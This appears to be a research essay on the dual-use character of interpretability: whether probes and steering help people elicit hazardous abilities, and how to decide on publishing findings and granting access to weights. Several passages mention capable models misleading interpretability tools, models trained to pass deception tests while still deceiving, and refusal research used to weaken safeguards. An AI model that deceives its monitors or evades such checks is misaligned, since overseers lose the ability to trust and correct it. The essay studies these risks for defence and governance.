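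Defenders can recover some of the missing knowledge. Since a filtered model can use what it reads in its prompt, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could connect it to a medical library for approved users only. A developer who keeps the knowledge in separate modules could switch one on. A laboratory with its own sequences could retrain an open protein model, in which case it helps that the knowledge is easy to restore. All of these are easier for an established institution than for a small clinic or a lone researcher, so the missing knowledge mainly hurts honest users with few resources.

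## How reading a model can help someone elicit from it

A published method for detecting a property inside a model may also help people get the model to produce that property. The argument for this has three steps:

1. A tool that detects a property gives a score, a direction in the activations, or both.
2. People can use a score to select outputs and a direction to steer them.
3. A good detector therefore makes it cheaper to get the property out of the model.

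The first step holds for linear probes, where $w \cdot h$ is the score and $w$ is the direction, but it holds less well for some other ways of reading. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces which parts of a model cause others to attend to a particular word, using only a single run on a single prompt. On a task where the model must identify which of two named people receives something, the traces of Gemma-2 2B average 87 components and 215 links. Each link comes with a direction, but that direction explains one instance of attention on one prompt, and in GPT-2 the traces changed with the order of the names. Someone who wanted to steer the model this way would still have to find out which of these directions matter on other prompts.

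### Choosing among candidates

Suppose a historian wants to know when several hundred village bridges opened, and confirming a date takes a trip to an archive. A base model suggests dates, and a share $p$ of its suggestions are right. A probe flags a share $t$ of the right suggestions and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. Among the flagged suggestions,

$$\frac{\text{right}}{\text{wrong}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

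If $p = 0.05$, the historian needs about 20 trips for each confirmed date without the probe. A probe that flags 90% of the right suggestions and 10% of the wrong ones multiplies the odds that a flagged suggestion is right by nine, so the historian needs only about 3 trips. If $p = 0.001$, the same probe reduces 1,000 trips to 112, which is still a lot. If the model never suggests the right date, no probe can help, which is why selection gained so little in *Inside-Out*.

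The formula also assumes that the probe's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong suggestions. If the model keeps suggesting the same wrong date and the probe gives that date a high score, further samples only repeat the error. A probe that reads only the question can't choose among the samples for that question, because they all start from the same prompt and share the activations it reads. It could only help the historian decide which questions to ask the model.

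A small sample of a model's answers offers little to choose from. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, asked three post-trained models 4,000 factual questions and took each model's most likely answer and five random samples. The models declined to answer most of the questions. Each model had only 33 to 71 questions where its most likely answer was wrong and at least one sample was right. More sampling would have found more of these, since an answer with a 5% chance of appearing in each sample is absent from all five about 77% of the time.

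A probe helps little when answers are easy to check. For example, a programmer who can run tests on every candidate program doesn't need one. Using a probe to select answers is most useful for questions that the model sometimes gets right but whose answers people find hard to check.

### Adding the detected direction back

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) is an early and influential attempt to steer a model using what a probe finds. The method uses questions and answers that people have labelled as correct or incorrect to find attention heads (parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier words) whose activations separate the two. It then shifts those activations towards the correct side while the model writes. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, describe tests in which the method more than doubled the baseline's performance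 for some combinations of model and concept, but made no difference or did harm for others.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared detection with steering on 500 concepts in two instruction-tuned Gemma models. The supervised methods received up to 144 examples per concept, half of which contained the concept. A language model then gave each steered text three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a text that fails on one scores badly.

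| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature that detects the concept best | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

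The linear probe was one of the best detectors but one of the worst methods for steering. In the two autoencoder rows, choosing the feature by how well it detected the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse.

A probe can improve its accuracy by using parts of the activations that are unrelated to the property it detects, which can make its direction less effective for changing that property. Imagine activations with two entries. The first is higher by 1 in positive reviews than in negative ones, but it also rises and falls with the length of the review. The second tracks only length. Subtracting the second entry from the first cancels the effect of length, so the best probe has the direction $(1, -1)$. The average difference between positive and negative reviews is $(1, 0)$, and a push of size 1 in that direction raises the first entry by 1.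 A push of the same size along the probe's direction raises the first entry by only 0.71 and lowers the second by 0.71.

Sadeghi and Becker tested this idea on real activations with a family of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference in means, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary among texts with the same label. A small $\lambda$ corrects strongly for that variation, as the best probe does in the example. A very large $\lambda$ leaves the plain difference in means. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted each push so that it changed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

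In all three models, for both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference in means than the best direction for detection was. The best probe for truthfulness had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference in means, but the best probe for sentiment steered about as well. So a direction that detects well may not steer well, and a researcher has to test it to find out.

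A direction that detects a concept can even steer the model away from it. Torop and colleagues found directions in single attention heads that separated texts with a concept from texts without it very well, but reliably suppressed the concept when added. They found such directions in three models and for five concepts. When they added one, heads in later layers that also detect the concept responded as if it were absent, which let them identify inverted directions without generating any text. Flipping the sign of the directions that this test identified as inverted improved the results of *Inference-Time Intervention* in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. Reading more of the model's activations thus corrected a steering failure, which supports the argument that being able to detect a concept helps someone make the model produce it.

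Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, give an example of steering that fails for a different reason. They asked a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model questions about real and invented places, such as what the capital of Norlandia is. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly. They wanted the model to decline to answer questions about invented places, but adding the difference between the two kinds' mean activations made it invent *more* answers. The labels described the question, not whether the model declined to answer. The direction apparently represented something like an unfamiliar name, and strengthening it didn't make the model decline. On a harder set of invented facts, turning a different detecting direction by 15 degrees towards one that promotes words like "No" and "cannot" raised the share of declined answers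 from 13% to 60%.

They also measured a cosine similarity of 0.12 between the detecting direction and the direction that makes the model decline, and the value was almost exactly the same in the base model and the instruction-tuned one. They take this as a sign that the gap arises in pretraining. But they read both directions off the weights that turn activations into words, so the match might only show that later training hardly changed those weights.

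*Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports a similar separation for human values. Its probes detected fairly well which values a text emphasised, but their directions were almost at right angles to the ones that steered the model. But angles alone are weak evidence, because Galeone and colleagues found that the cosine between two separately built directions is near chance both for behaviours that are easy to steer and for those that aren't. Direct steering tests, like those in *AxBench*, are stronger evidence.

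Probes have also been used successfully to steer models. *RAPTOR* (2026) reuses probe directions for steering and reports near-perfect control, but it measures control largely by the probe's own score. Adding a probe's direction to the activations raises that score by simple arithmetic, regardless of how the text changes. A more persuasive result is that the method changed the sentiment of the generated text more than a rival method did, with comparable quality.

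Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, offer better evidence. They matched autoencoder features to the tags that users had put on forum posts, such as "baseball", and kept those that also measurably affected the model's output. Steering with these features came close to LoRA fine-tuning on the *AxBench* test. Even features chosen only for how well they detected a tag were surprisingly good at producing the tagged topic. Topics may be an easy case, since steering towards baseball suits almost any sentence in a text about baseball, while steering towards truth has to favour different words in every answer.

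The fact that probe directions steer models poorly also gives less protection than it seems to. Training a probe takes the same labelled texts as calculating a difference in means, so if a paper publishes its data, someone can ignore the probe and steer with the difference in means instead. People have also used research on how refusal works in models to weaken it.

Even a good steering direction mostly changes behaviour that was already close to changing. Sadeghi and Becker built one for saying "I don't know" and tested it on questions the models had got wrong. Steering raised a model's rate of declining to answer by 18 to 44 percentage points where its wrong answers had varied, but by only 2 to 5 points where it had kept giving the same wrong answer.

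A direction found in one model can be used in another. Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between the activations of each pair of models, using ordinary text with no labels for the concept. A probe transferred through this map kept 81–91% of its above-chance performance. A steering direction kept 44–93% of its effect, and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 comparisons. Sharing such findings may therefore help people who want to monitor other models more than people who want to steer them, though the maps may cause part of the loss in steering.

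### What it would cost without a detector

Whether a detector makes a property easier to produce depends on what other methods are available. In *AxBench*, fine-tuning had an overall steering score about six times as high as the probe's, using only the positive half of the probe's training examples. Fine-tuning needs more computation than a steering vector, but both need access to the weights, so someone who can steer a model can usually fine-tune it too. Prompting scored higher still and needs no access to the model's internals.

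In one of the clearest cases of successful steering, Galeone and colleagues found a direction that removed unwanted formatting marks from a model's output every time. Asking the model to leave out the marks also worked every time, so a detector may add little to prompting.

Jørgensen and Hansen object that comparing steering with prompting is a little unfair, because developers train these models to follow instructions. Base models often respond poorly to a plain request, so steering might compare better with prompting there, but *AxBench* tested instruction-tuned models. For a base model, the strongest alternative to steering would probably be a prompt with a few worked examples.

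A supervised detector also needs labeled examples, which are cheap for familiar concepts. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write theirs for less than $0.00006 each, so a full set for one concept cost under a cent. But if another model can write examples of a concept on request, someone who wants such text can get it from that model directly. A supervised detector can't be trained for a property that nobody can label.

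This requirement is easy to miss in some methods. *MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that uses reading directly for eliciting. It locates the features that carry an answer, verifies that they affect the output, and adds them back so that the model gives the answer. But as the paper describes them, the first stage compares activations for the correct answer with activations for the wrong ones, and the second measures which features make the correct answer more probable. A person would have to know the answer to each question before eliciting it. The hybrid reasoning models had a milder form of the same problem, since their vectors came from a model that had already learned to reason.

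A detector is most useful when it works on questions that people can't label. Mallen and colleagues' probes on "quirky" models did this to some extent. They were trained on easy questions and still found much of the truth on hard ones, so someone could use such a probe to choose among answers that they couldn't check themselves. Detecting a property can therefore help someone produce it, but the model has to produce the property occasionally already, or be close to doing so, and the property has to be hard to ask for and hard to check. Otherwise, a prompt or some training examples will probably work better.

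### When people learn from the model

Selection and steering both get the model to produce something. Reading can also teach the researcher something the model has learned, and then the researcher no longer needs the model.

Sharkey and colleagues describe an approach, usually called "microscope AI", in which researchers train a network to model a body of data, then use interpretability methods to find which patterns it relies on. A network can learn complicated patterns from more data than any person could read, and some of those patterns may be new to science. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, suggested the approach, and Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety, discussed it as a way to benefit from very capable systems without letting them act.

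The best-known example comes from chess. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) studied AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself rather than imitating human games, so it might have learned things human players hadn't. Schut and colleagues extracted concepts from it that appeared to be new, found positions that illustrated each one, and showed these positions to four top grandmasters. All four got better at solving such positions, without any improvement in AlphaZero itself. The sample was small, and getting better at chosen positions doesn't necessarily mean winning more games.

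Such work complicates the distinction between reading and eliciting, because it can count as pure reading even though it transfers an ability from the model to people. Safeguards on the model have no effect on that ability afterwards, because a grandmaster who has understood an idea can use or teach it without AlphaZero.

Sharkey and colleagues cite examples from other fields. Researchers studied a network trained on defendants' photographs and judges' decisions to see how facial features affect those decisions. Others analysed an image network and found previously unknown features of an immune cell's shape that help predict which proteins the cell makes.

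This route doesn't require labels for what people hope to learn, since a sparse autoencoder can find features without them. But someone still has to look at the passages or positions that activate a feature and recognise what they have in common, which is hardest when the idea is new. If the feature means nothing to an expert, it may be a discovery or an artefact of the method. Chess players can test a supposed discovery by playing out the position, but testing one in biology may take months in a laboratory.

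How much reading a model helps someone also depends on their existing skill. The four players who learned from AlphaZero were among the best in the world, and a beginner shown the same positions would probably have learned much less.

### Knowledge that no person has yet

Most dangerous knowledge in a language model comes from texts that people wrote. Finding where the model stores this knowledge may make it easier to elicit, but reveals nothing new to the world. But if the model contains dangerous knowledge that no person has, reading the model could be hazardous even without any selection or steering.

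A network trained on thousands of past lottery draws might learn that one type of machine slightly favours balls painted in a certain batch, which no inspector has noticed. A researcher studying how the network makes its predictions could then find a feature that is active only for those balls. Once she understood the feature, she could cheat the lottery without having prompted, steered or retrained the network, and so could anyone who read her paper. In Bostrom's terms, this is an idea hazard.

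The usual comparison with other sources offers no reassurance when a discovery exists only in one network's weights. No other source contains the discovery, so any uplift it provides is due entirely to the model and the person who read it.

A hazardous case would need a network that has found a dangerous pattern, a method that puts the pattern into a form people can understand, and a practical way to act on it. The AlphaZero work suggests that, in a harmless subject, people can come to understand a pattern that a network has found. Neither that work nor the other discoveries Sharkey and colleagues describe gave anyone the means to do serious harm. This is only weak evidence that no hazardous case has occurred, because a researcher who made such a discovery would have good reason not to publish it. Barez and colleagues list malicious exploitation among the risks of mechanistic interpretability.

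Screening for such discoveries is difficult because nobody can write a proxy question about a discovery that hasn't been made. Developers can filter training data or test for known dangerous knowledge because experts can describe what they are looking for. For new discoveries, a research team could at most identify the subjects in which a finding is likely to be dangerous and decide, before looking inside the model, who will see the results.

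## Publishing findings and giving access to weights

A team that finds something inside a base model has to decide whom to tell, and the model's developer has to decide who can have access to the weights. Both decisions are hard to reverse, because readers keep copies of a paper and remember its method, and the developer can't take back weights that people have downloaded.

### Faster progress and help for misusers

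Publishing a finding could do harm by speeding up AI progress in general, which would leave less time to make powerful systems safe. People in this debate call that a capability externality. Publishing could also help someone misuse a model that already exists.

A way to train models at half the cost would speed up progress but do little for a misuser who already has a downloaded model. That misuser would gain more from a guide to eliciting what the model knows about one dangerous subject, which would do almost nothing for the field. A precaution against one of these harms can make the other worse. For example, sharing an insight only with the leading AI companies keeps it from most misusers but gives it to the people best able to build more powerful models with it.

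The forum essays from 2022 and 2023 that set out this debate are mostly about faster AI progress, even where they use arguments from biosecurity, a field that deals with misuse. More recent work is often about misuse itself, so some of the apparent disagreement between the two arises because they address different concerns.

### Judging each finding separately

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Marius Hobbhahn and LawrenceC (2023) argue for judging each finding separately, by how much it helps alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) compared with how much it helps capabilities. They favor publishing by default because alignment is probably a hard problem, and people can divide up the work only if they can read each other's results. Publishing also attracts newcomers, and authors take more care with work that strangers will check. They would hold a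 finding back if it advanced capabilities more than alignment.

Interpretability work could advance capabilities by directly producing a better model, inspiring capability research, or giving capability researchers tools for faster experiments. Hobbhahn and LawrenceC knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. But two papers on improving capabilities had cited Anthropic's work on induction heads (parts of a network that continue patterns from earlier in the text) as a core motivation, and the papers' authors confirmed this.

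The spillover looks larger under a broad definition of interpretability. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, credits sustained study of attention mechanisms with many fundamental improvements to models, though it adds that some of this study may have been informal analysis mixed with intuition and trial and error. Elliot McKernon (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, gives the example of DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which showed how model size should grow with computing power and led directly to a better model. Because that paper compared the results of many training runs and did not examine activations, it is good evidence that understanding models can speed up progress but weak evidence about the effect of reading their internals.

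Marius and Lawrence recommend sharing riskier work with fewer people. A team can circulate a private document among people it trusts, post on an alignment forum, release a preprint or submit to a conference. Each successive option generally reaches more readers who care about capabilities but not alignment. Marius and Lawrence consider probing fairly safe and finding one more circuit (a group of components that together do one job) very safe. They worry most about foundational insights because they could change how people design or train models. They also expect a few findings to have most of the effect, so a researcher whose five minor papers did no harm can't infer that a major one will be harmless.

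Their own essay contains a strong objection to this approach. They think a tool's usefulness for capabilities probably grows in proportion to its usefulness for alignment. If so, the ratio is about the same for every finding and can't help anyone choose between them. Lucius, one of several researchers whose opinions they collected, thinks interpretability has done little for capabilities because researchers still understand so little. He thinks proper alignment requires enough understanding to write a program about as good as GPT-2 by hand, without training, and he would expect that understanding to bring large capability gains too.

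Neel Nanda, whom they also asked, thinks the choice of what to research matters more than the choice of what to publish. He thinks the indirect effects of a result are too hard to track, and worries that trying to track them would paralyse the field. But he thinks it is worth asking whether a result would directly help a capabilities researcher without adding to anyone's understanding of models. This question seems more useful in practice than the ratio, because a team can answer it about a finding it already has.

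The relative size of the two fields matters too. Suppose a paper saves each of 100 interpretability researchers a month of work and each of 10,000 capability researchers an hour. The totals are similar (roughly 16,000 and 10,000 hours), but the smaller field has moved forward by a month and the larger one by only an hour. This favours publishing, as long as the paper is much more useful to the people it was meant for.

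### Whether interpretability favours defenders

In an earlier post, *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (2022), Hobbhahn gave a more general reason for optimism. A technology has a defender's advantage if it helps people protect against a threat more than it helps people cause it. Better ventilation, for example, reduces the spread of many diseases without showing anyone how to start an outbreak.

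Hobbhahn argues that a good interpretability tool helps alignment immediately, because people can act on what they see, for example by switching off a dangerous system. A capabilities researcher with the same tool still has to develop an improvement. Nobody has to create a new dangerous ability to test the tool, and developers can use it during training, before release. He also thinks that alignment more or less requires interpretability, whereas capabilities researchers can try things and keep whatever raises the score.

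He concedes that the advantage varies. General methods have more of it than a detailed account of one phenomenon, which may have almost none. His example was Nanda's analysis of the small network that does clock arithmetic, which he thought might one day help people train models faster. Nanda replied that this kind of interpretability work worried him least, because it concerns toy models and any effect on capabilities would be too indirect to predict. Both thought it was right to publish the analysis.

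In the most substantial reply to the post, a commenter argued that a very capable AI trained on the internet would already have learned how a published tool works and what researchers expect to see, and could use this to mislead them. Barez and colleagues also think that sufficiently capable models may learn to encode information in ways that resist published methods. Marius and Lawrence describe a more ordinary version of the problem, which can arise without a scheming model. A developer could train a model against a public test for deception until it passes, even though it still deceives people in ways the test doesn't cover. They advise keeping some tests in reserve.

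The "attacker" in Hobbhahn's argument is also a capabilities researcher, not a misuser. For misuse, the advantage depends on who controls the model. A company that hosts its model can monitor activations in every user's session and block the misuse it finds, but it can't make people run the monitor on copies they download.

### Closing the work if it succeeds

Nate Soares is less optimistic in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). He supports interpretability research but doesn't think all of it should stay public forever. At the time, he guessed that the field was not close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would stop it from growing. But if the field became good enough to make a real difference to safety, he expected it to find serious capability improvements before it made anyone safe. Researchers would need to have stopped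 publishing by then. He would like a network of people from different organisations who share results freely with one another and commit not to use them to advance capabilities.

He admits that secrecy slows research, and he thinks it is much more urgent to stop publishing work directly about capabilities. 1a3orn, commenting on his post, replied that people underestimate how much secrecy slows research when they imagine that one big insight will solve interpretability. If the field instead needs good software tools, thousands of users have to try them, complain about them and fix them, as happened with PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. 1a3orn would accept capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily.

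The history of sparse autoencoders supports this reply. Researchers could compare the leading designs because they were published, and this led them to find that random autoencoders score almost as well as trained ones on common tests. A closed research network might have relied on those tests for much longer.

Soares's proposal also requires someone to notice the turning point before publishing the insight that marks it. Another commenter suggested that the turning point may come sooner than one would expect from the field's record. As models get more expensive, capability researchers can afford fewer trial-and-error experiments and may turn to interpretability for ideas. Switching to private sharing at short notice would be difficult. Lucius noted that organisations had few ways to share research in confidence, and suggested starting with non-disclosure agreements, even if these relied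 only on honour.

### Disclosure without closing the field

Barez and colleagues write mainly about direct help to attackers. They accept that interpretability is inherently dual-use (useful to attackers as well as defenders). But they don't think this justifies restricting the research, because openness lets others check results and find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. They recommend that researchers disclose findings responsibly by weighing the harm of publishing a detailed analysis of safety-critical behaviour, withholding the analysis when the harm is too great, and working with the developer to fix a weakness before describing it in public. They also recommend that developers combine several independent safeguards and test them against people who know exactly how the safeguards work.

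This approach works best for hosted models. In software security, a researcher reports a flaw to the company and waits for a fix before publishing. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), a set of tests for weaknesses in safeguards, warns that nobody can centrally patch open-weight models. For copies people have already downloaded, a three-month delay only postpones when the same weakness becomes public. The researcher then has to decide whether to publish at all, and not publishing is a restriction even if it is voluntary.

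The benchmark's guidance also suggests making this choice by judging whether the information merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. It recommends that public reports give overall results, broad categories of attack, scoring methods and cleaned-up examples. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), a study of how people can manipulate the sources that AI search engines cite, follows similar reasoning. The researchers published their measurements but withheld the templates for generating content. They argued that companies already sell this kind of manipulation, so the measurements give manipulators little they can't buy, while defenders need them to decide what to fix first.

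Authors often address such questions in a conference checklist, where they describe their safeguards for releases with a high risk of misuse. Three 2026 papers on sparse autoencoders answered "not applicable". *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) did so on the grounds that its model has no high risk of misuse. *ScopeSAE* (2026) releases only research code. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) also releases trained autoencoders, which it says belong to small and medium-sized models and have "no demonstrated dual-use risk". These answers are probably right, but the lack of a demonstrated risk is reassuring only if somebody has looked for one. Language models can't yet check for such risks reliably, since Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* that the models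 disagree strongly about how far people could misuse published research.

### The weights that allow reading also allow retraining

Disclosure rules apply only after someone has made a finding, and outsiders can't make findings of this kind about most closed models. A closed model that returns only text doesn't even provide the output probabilities that the hidden-knowledge experiments used for comparison. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* points out that the developer can also change or retire a closed model, after which nobody can repeat earlier experiments. Open weights solve these problems, though some questions still require the training data or code.

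The same weights allow both reading and retraining, so a developer who withholds them to prevent retraining also prevents outsiders from reading the model. Withholding them restricts elicitation less, because elicitation needs less access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three kinds of access for outside evaluators. Black-box access lets them send prompts and see the outputs. Grey-box access also lets them see some internal values, such as output probabilities or certain activations. White-box access lets them see all activations and fine-tune the model. Even with black-box access, evaluators can test a version of the model that doesn't refuse, with the surrounding filters switched off, and so elicit dangerous abilities without being able to read anything inside the model.

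Four forms of access offer different compromises:

| Form of access | What it allows | What it prevents | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Anyone can read, steer and retrain the model, and repeat others' experiments | Almost nothing after the download | The developer can't recall the model or add safeguards later |
| Open release after data filtering | The same research on every subject that remains | Use of the missing knowledge, until someone restores it | Defenders lose the knowledge too, and nobody can study how this model would have represented it |
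| Supervised interface to the internals | Measurements and edits that the operator supports | Taking the weights away, and unsupervised retraining | The operator has to build, host and monitor the service |
| On-site access for vetted researchers | Nearly everything, including fine-tuning | Copying the weights, if the site is secure | Vetting and supervision are slow, and few people can take part |

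Data filtering gives only limited protection when the removed data is public, as the experiment with viral proteins showed. But it lets researchers study everything else in the model without asking permission, which they can't do through an interface or with on-site access.

The operator of a model can provide an interface that returns activations for any text a researcher sends but refuses every change to the weights. This is enough to train a probe but not to find out whether the model uses what the probe detects, because that requires an intervention. If the operator lets researchers add directions to the activations, the researchers can also steer the model. The operator could permit this on harmless prompts and record every edit, though this would take staff time and limit researchers' freedom to try unexpected things.

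The technology has other limits. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators could use output probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture, which companies want to keep secret. Secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments for sensitive data, currently need all parties to be online at once. Other privacy tools may have to become more efficient before they can handle very large models. But hosting a language model by itself isn't new. OpenAI originally offered GPT-3 without the filters, hidden instructions and search tools that can come with a commercial model today.

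On-site access relies more on people and buildings than on software. Charnock and colleagues list precautions that other industries already use, such as screening visitors, escorting them and giving them temporary accounts limited to what their work requires. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes clean rooms, isolated environments for analysing sensitive information, and clean teams, whose members see confidential material but stay out of their organisation's competitive decisions. Such arrangements suit a base model without trained refusals, which a company would hesitate to offer through a public interface.

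*Beyond Release* (2025) warns that a developer who selects researchers by their expertise in priority areas may miss contributions that nobody foresaw. *Beyond the Binary* proposes letting only researchers with verified credentials download the riskiest models. These researchers would have the same freedom as under an open release, but if one of them leaked the weights, anyone could obtain the model. *Beyond the Binary* also asks whether some future models will be too capable for any tier of open access to be safe.

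Companies gave outsiders much less than this in 2025. Most third-party evaluators had only black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Charnock and colleagues found that some evaluators had gained more time and could read the model's written reasoning. But evaluators still usually had days, not weeks. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, which both test models for dangerous behaviour, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

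Governments have asked for more access without saying exactly how much. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, which can mean best practice, the state of the art or more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues match each of these terms to a level of access. They suggest that black-box access with little other information might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access with substantial information for a large jump in capability, and white-box access with comprehensive information for a step change in capability or when the decision to release depends on the results.

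Even the highest of these levels is meant for people who test a particular model for danger, so it wouldn't help a university group that wants to know how pretraining stores facts. Such groups will probably keep depending on open weights, which governments may also restrict, as Beijing's draft export controls suggest.

### Four findings to publish or withhold

For any finding, a team can ask what it reveals, who would learn something new from it, what the easiest alternative is, and whether anyone can undo the publication. Publication is almost always irreversible, but it does less lasting harm if a developer can still change the model.

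There is a strong case for publishing **a probe for factual truth**. It reveals a direction in one model's activations and how well that direction separates true statements from false ones. This is useful new information mainly for people who want to monitor the model. Someone who wants to misuse the model gains little, because the probe can only choose among answers the model already gives, and they could often look up the answers instead. Publishing it would probably have little effect on general progress either, since choosing answers with a probe improved accuracy only slightly in *Inside-Out*.

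The answer changes if a company relies on this probe to catch false statements by a deployed model. A developer could then, even unintentionally, train a model until the probe no longer detected its false statements. Publishing the method while keeping some trained probes and test questions private would reduce this risk, but it would also make the company's claims harder to check.

**A sparse autoencoder for an open biology model** is harder to judge in advance. Releasing it gives people a long list of features, and anyone can run the model to see which sequences activate each one. Most of the interpretable features will probably match something biologists already know, but a few might correspond to patterns that nobody has described.

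Since the model is open, others could train their own autoencoder. Releasing the trained one mostly saves them computing costs, but expert labels would save them skilled work that is harder to replace. The team could therefore ask specialists to examine the features that respond mainly to sensitive groups of organisms, then publish the autoencoder and most of the labels. If the model's developers had filtered those organisms out of the training data, the review would probably find less, though the model may have learned some of the same patterns from related proteins.

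**A score on a hazardous-knowledge test** shows how one model compares with others. Governments, customers and outside researchers can't run a private test themselves, so the score gives them new information. Someone planning misuse could use the score to pick a model, but they could also try several models or pick the one with the best general scores. A single overall score therefore gives them little help, while separate scores for narrow topics give them more. The MLCommons benchmark guidance would support publishing the overall score, the scoring method and the uncertainty, without the questions.

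Timing matters more here than secrecy. If the developer hosts the model, it can strengthen the safeguards and then publish the score. If it plans an open release, a high score is most useful before the release, when it can still change the decision. A score published afterwards can warn people, but the developer can't change the weights they have already downloaded.

**A method for eliciting capabilities with few resources** raises both kinds of concern. If a team develops it on mathematics problems, as with the 13-parameter adapter, it could speed up general progress by reducing the resources needed to improve models. It also helps evaluators, whose methods have to be as good as a misuser's.

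How much a published recipe helps a misuser depends on which obstacle it removes. The computing needed to retrain a filtered language model of 7 billion parameters is already cheap, so a recipe that cut its cost to a tenth would hardly matter. Good training material on a dangerous subject can be much harder to obtain, so a recipe that needed only a few examples instead of a large collection would help much more. It would also work on copies that people have already downloaded, which developers can't patch.

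One option is to publish the general method with its results on harmless tasks, and to give any version adapted to a dangerous subject only to developers and evaluators. Withholding the adapted version helps only if adapting the method takes real skill. Before publishing, the team therefore has to use proxy questions to test whether the general method works on dangerous subjects without changes.
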